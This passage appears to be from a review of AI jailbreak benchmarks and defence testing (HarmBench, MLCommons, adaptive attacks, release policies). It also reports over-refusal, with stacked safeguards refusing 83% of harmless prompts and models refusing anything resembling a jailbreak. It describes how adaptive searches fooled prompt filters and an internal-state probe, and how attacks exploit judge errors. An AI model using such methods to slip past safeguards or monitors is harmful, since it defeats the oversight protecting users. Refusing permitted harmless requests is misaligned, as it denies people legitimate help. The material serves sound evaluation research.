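HarmBench guards against overfitting mainly by reserving 410 behaviours for testing. Researchers may tune an attack or defence on the other 100 (40 self-contained requests and 20 each of the copyright, background-passage and image types), but not on the test behaviours or on requests with the same meaning. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to stop researchers from adjusting an "automated" attack by hand for each request, which would make the attack look more general than it is.

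The split holds out no attack methods, so it didn't stop GCG from serving both to train R2D2 and to test it.

HarmBench also has separate judges. Its main classifier produces the final score. Methods that need a judge during development can use a second classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues trained from Mistral 7B on half as much data. Earlier attacks such as PAIR and TAP used one judge for both jobs.

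On about 600 responses with human labels, the development judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two judges distinct enough given this overlap, but only three or four errors would coincide if they were unrelated. An attack that exploits the development judge's mistakes would therefore often fool the test judge too. Human labels for a sample of the final responses would be a stronger check.

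The MLCommons benchmark extends the separation to the target models. An attack that uses a model to refine its prompts may work unusually well on that model, so Maple and colleagues exclude models that help to build attacks or judge responses. They overlooked that one of the eight models they tested was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which an attack had used to write its prompts. They kept the model and disclosed the overlap, which they calculate was too small to change the model's grade. The next version of the benchmark will check for overlap by comparing the underlying models instead of the names that hosting services give them.

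### Room for attacks on a particular defence

A common interface works best when one attack can run against many defences without changes, but adaptive attacks have to be tailored to each defence. Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other external defences out of their main comparison because a good test of each would need its own attack. They thought an existing set of attacks could more easily measure defences inside the model. That now looks optimistic, because Nasr and colleagues completely broke circuit breakers, which are inside the model.

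A framework can still make adaptive attacks easier to build. Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted their genetic search to two kinds of safeguard. For safeguards that inspect the prompt, the search ran the same check as the deployed system and discarded any candidate it blocked. For safeguards that change how the model generates its answer, the search scored each candidate by the defended system's output. They report that they could not adapt the attack to one of the defences within their budget.

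These adjustments exposed a weakness that testing with stored prompts could have missed. One safeguard, a probe that reads the model's internal values, scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 93% of the time. Under the adaptive attack it blocked nothing, because the search found prompts whose scores fell in the normal range for harmless ones.

A toolkit could support such attacks, though not devise them, by giving them access to each defence's verdicts and scores and by letting users add code written for a single defence. Testers should also run the attacks against the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Where the data were good enough to compare, more attacks also got through than the separate measurements had predicted.

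### What a private test can and cannot protect

Private test sets keep developers from training on the prompts. Maple and colleagues see open judges as a risk too, because a developer can adjust a model until its answers pass.

Their benchmark starts with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and compares a model's answers to the plain requests with its answers to the same requests inside jailbreaks:

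resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbroken versions of them. The plain requests come from a public practice set, so only the jailbroken versions are secret.

Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, judging errors and prompts too garbled for the model to understand. A model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Keeping prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because training on public attacks can teach the same habit. A tester could detect it by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and counting the refusals.

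Keeping the prompts secret also limits which models a tester can include. Testing a closed model usually means sending the prompts to its developer, which could then train on them. Maple and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they could control what happened to the prompts.

### Who gains from runnable attacks

The strongest argument for publishing attack code is that it lets people with little time or money test a defence seriously. Without it, they may have to rebuild an attack from its paper and end up with a weaker copy, as happened in *Jailbreak Foundry*'s tests. Testing a defence only against weaker copies would make it look more effective than it is.

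*Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that runnable modules may also lower the barrier to misuse by making known attacks easier to repeat at scale. Wu and colleagues, whose Paper2Skill system also turns papers into reusable attacks, see the same risk and argue that it should determine what researchers publish and who can access what they withhold. Skilled attackers probably gain least, since they can write the code themselves. As AI agents get better at rebuilding attacks from papers, withholding the code for a published method will delay attackers less.

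Researchers have not settled on a common practice for releasing code and prompts. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a neighbouring field with similar risks. Half of the papers released their code or prompts. Of those, 70% recognised that their work could be misused, compared with 44% of the papers that released neither, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the releases.

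Projects can also publish some of their material and withhold the rest. Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench's code and data but removed details from the requests and background passages that could have helped a criminal. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, describes its successful strategies in general terms and withholds the exact prompts. Other researchers can ask the author for the full material, but only verified AI safety researchers can get summaries of two of the harmful goals.

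MLCommons uses a more formal version of this staged access. It publishes its classification of attacks, its scoring rules and its judge's measured error rates. It withholds the names of the specific attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the models and thresholds inside the judge. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and based it on the worst realistic harm. They also withhold each model's results for particular harms because they can't yet give reliable margins of error.

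The drawback is that most readers have to trust the results. Maple and colleagues say they could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They suggest reasonable causes, such as newer target models and different definitions of success. But mistakes in their copies of the attacks could also explain the difference, and outsiders can't check this without knowing which attacks they used. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

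Staged access also lets the benchmark's owner decide who can challenge it. A well-known laboratory is more likely to get approval than a student or a small company, and a critic may not get it at all. Clear access criteria and outside reviewers would reduce this problem.

One compromise is to publish a private test when a new one replaces it, so that others can check the old results. This suits models that a company hosts, because the company can fix the weaknesses before publication. It is riskier for open-weight models, because attacks that work on copies people have already downloaded will keep working, since nobody can update those copies.
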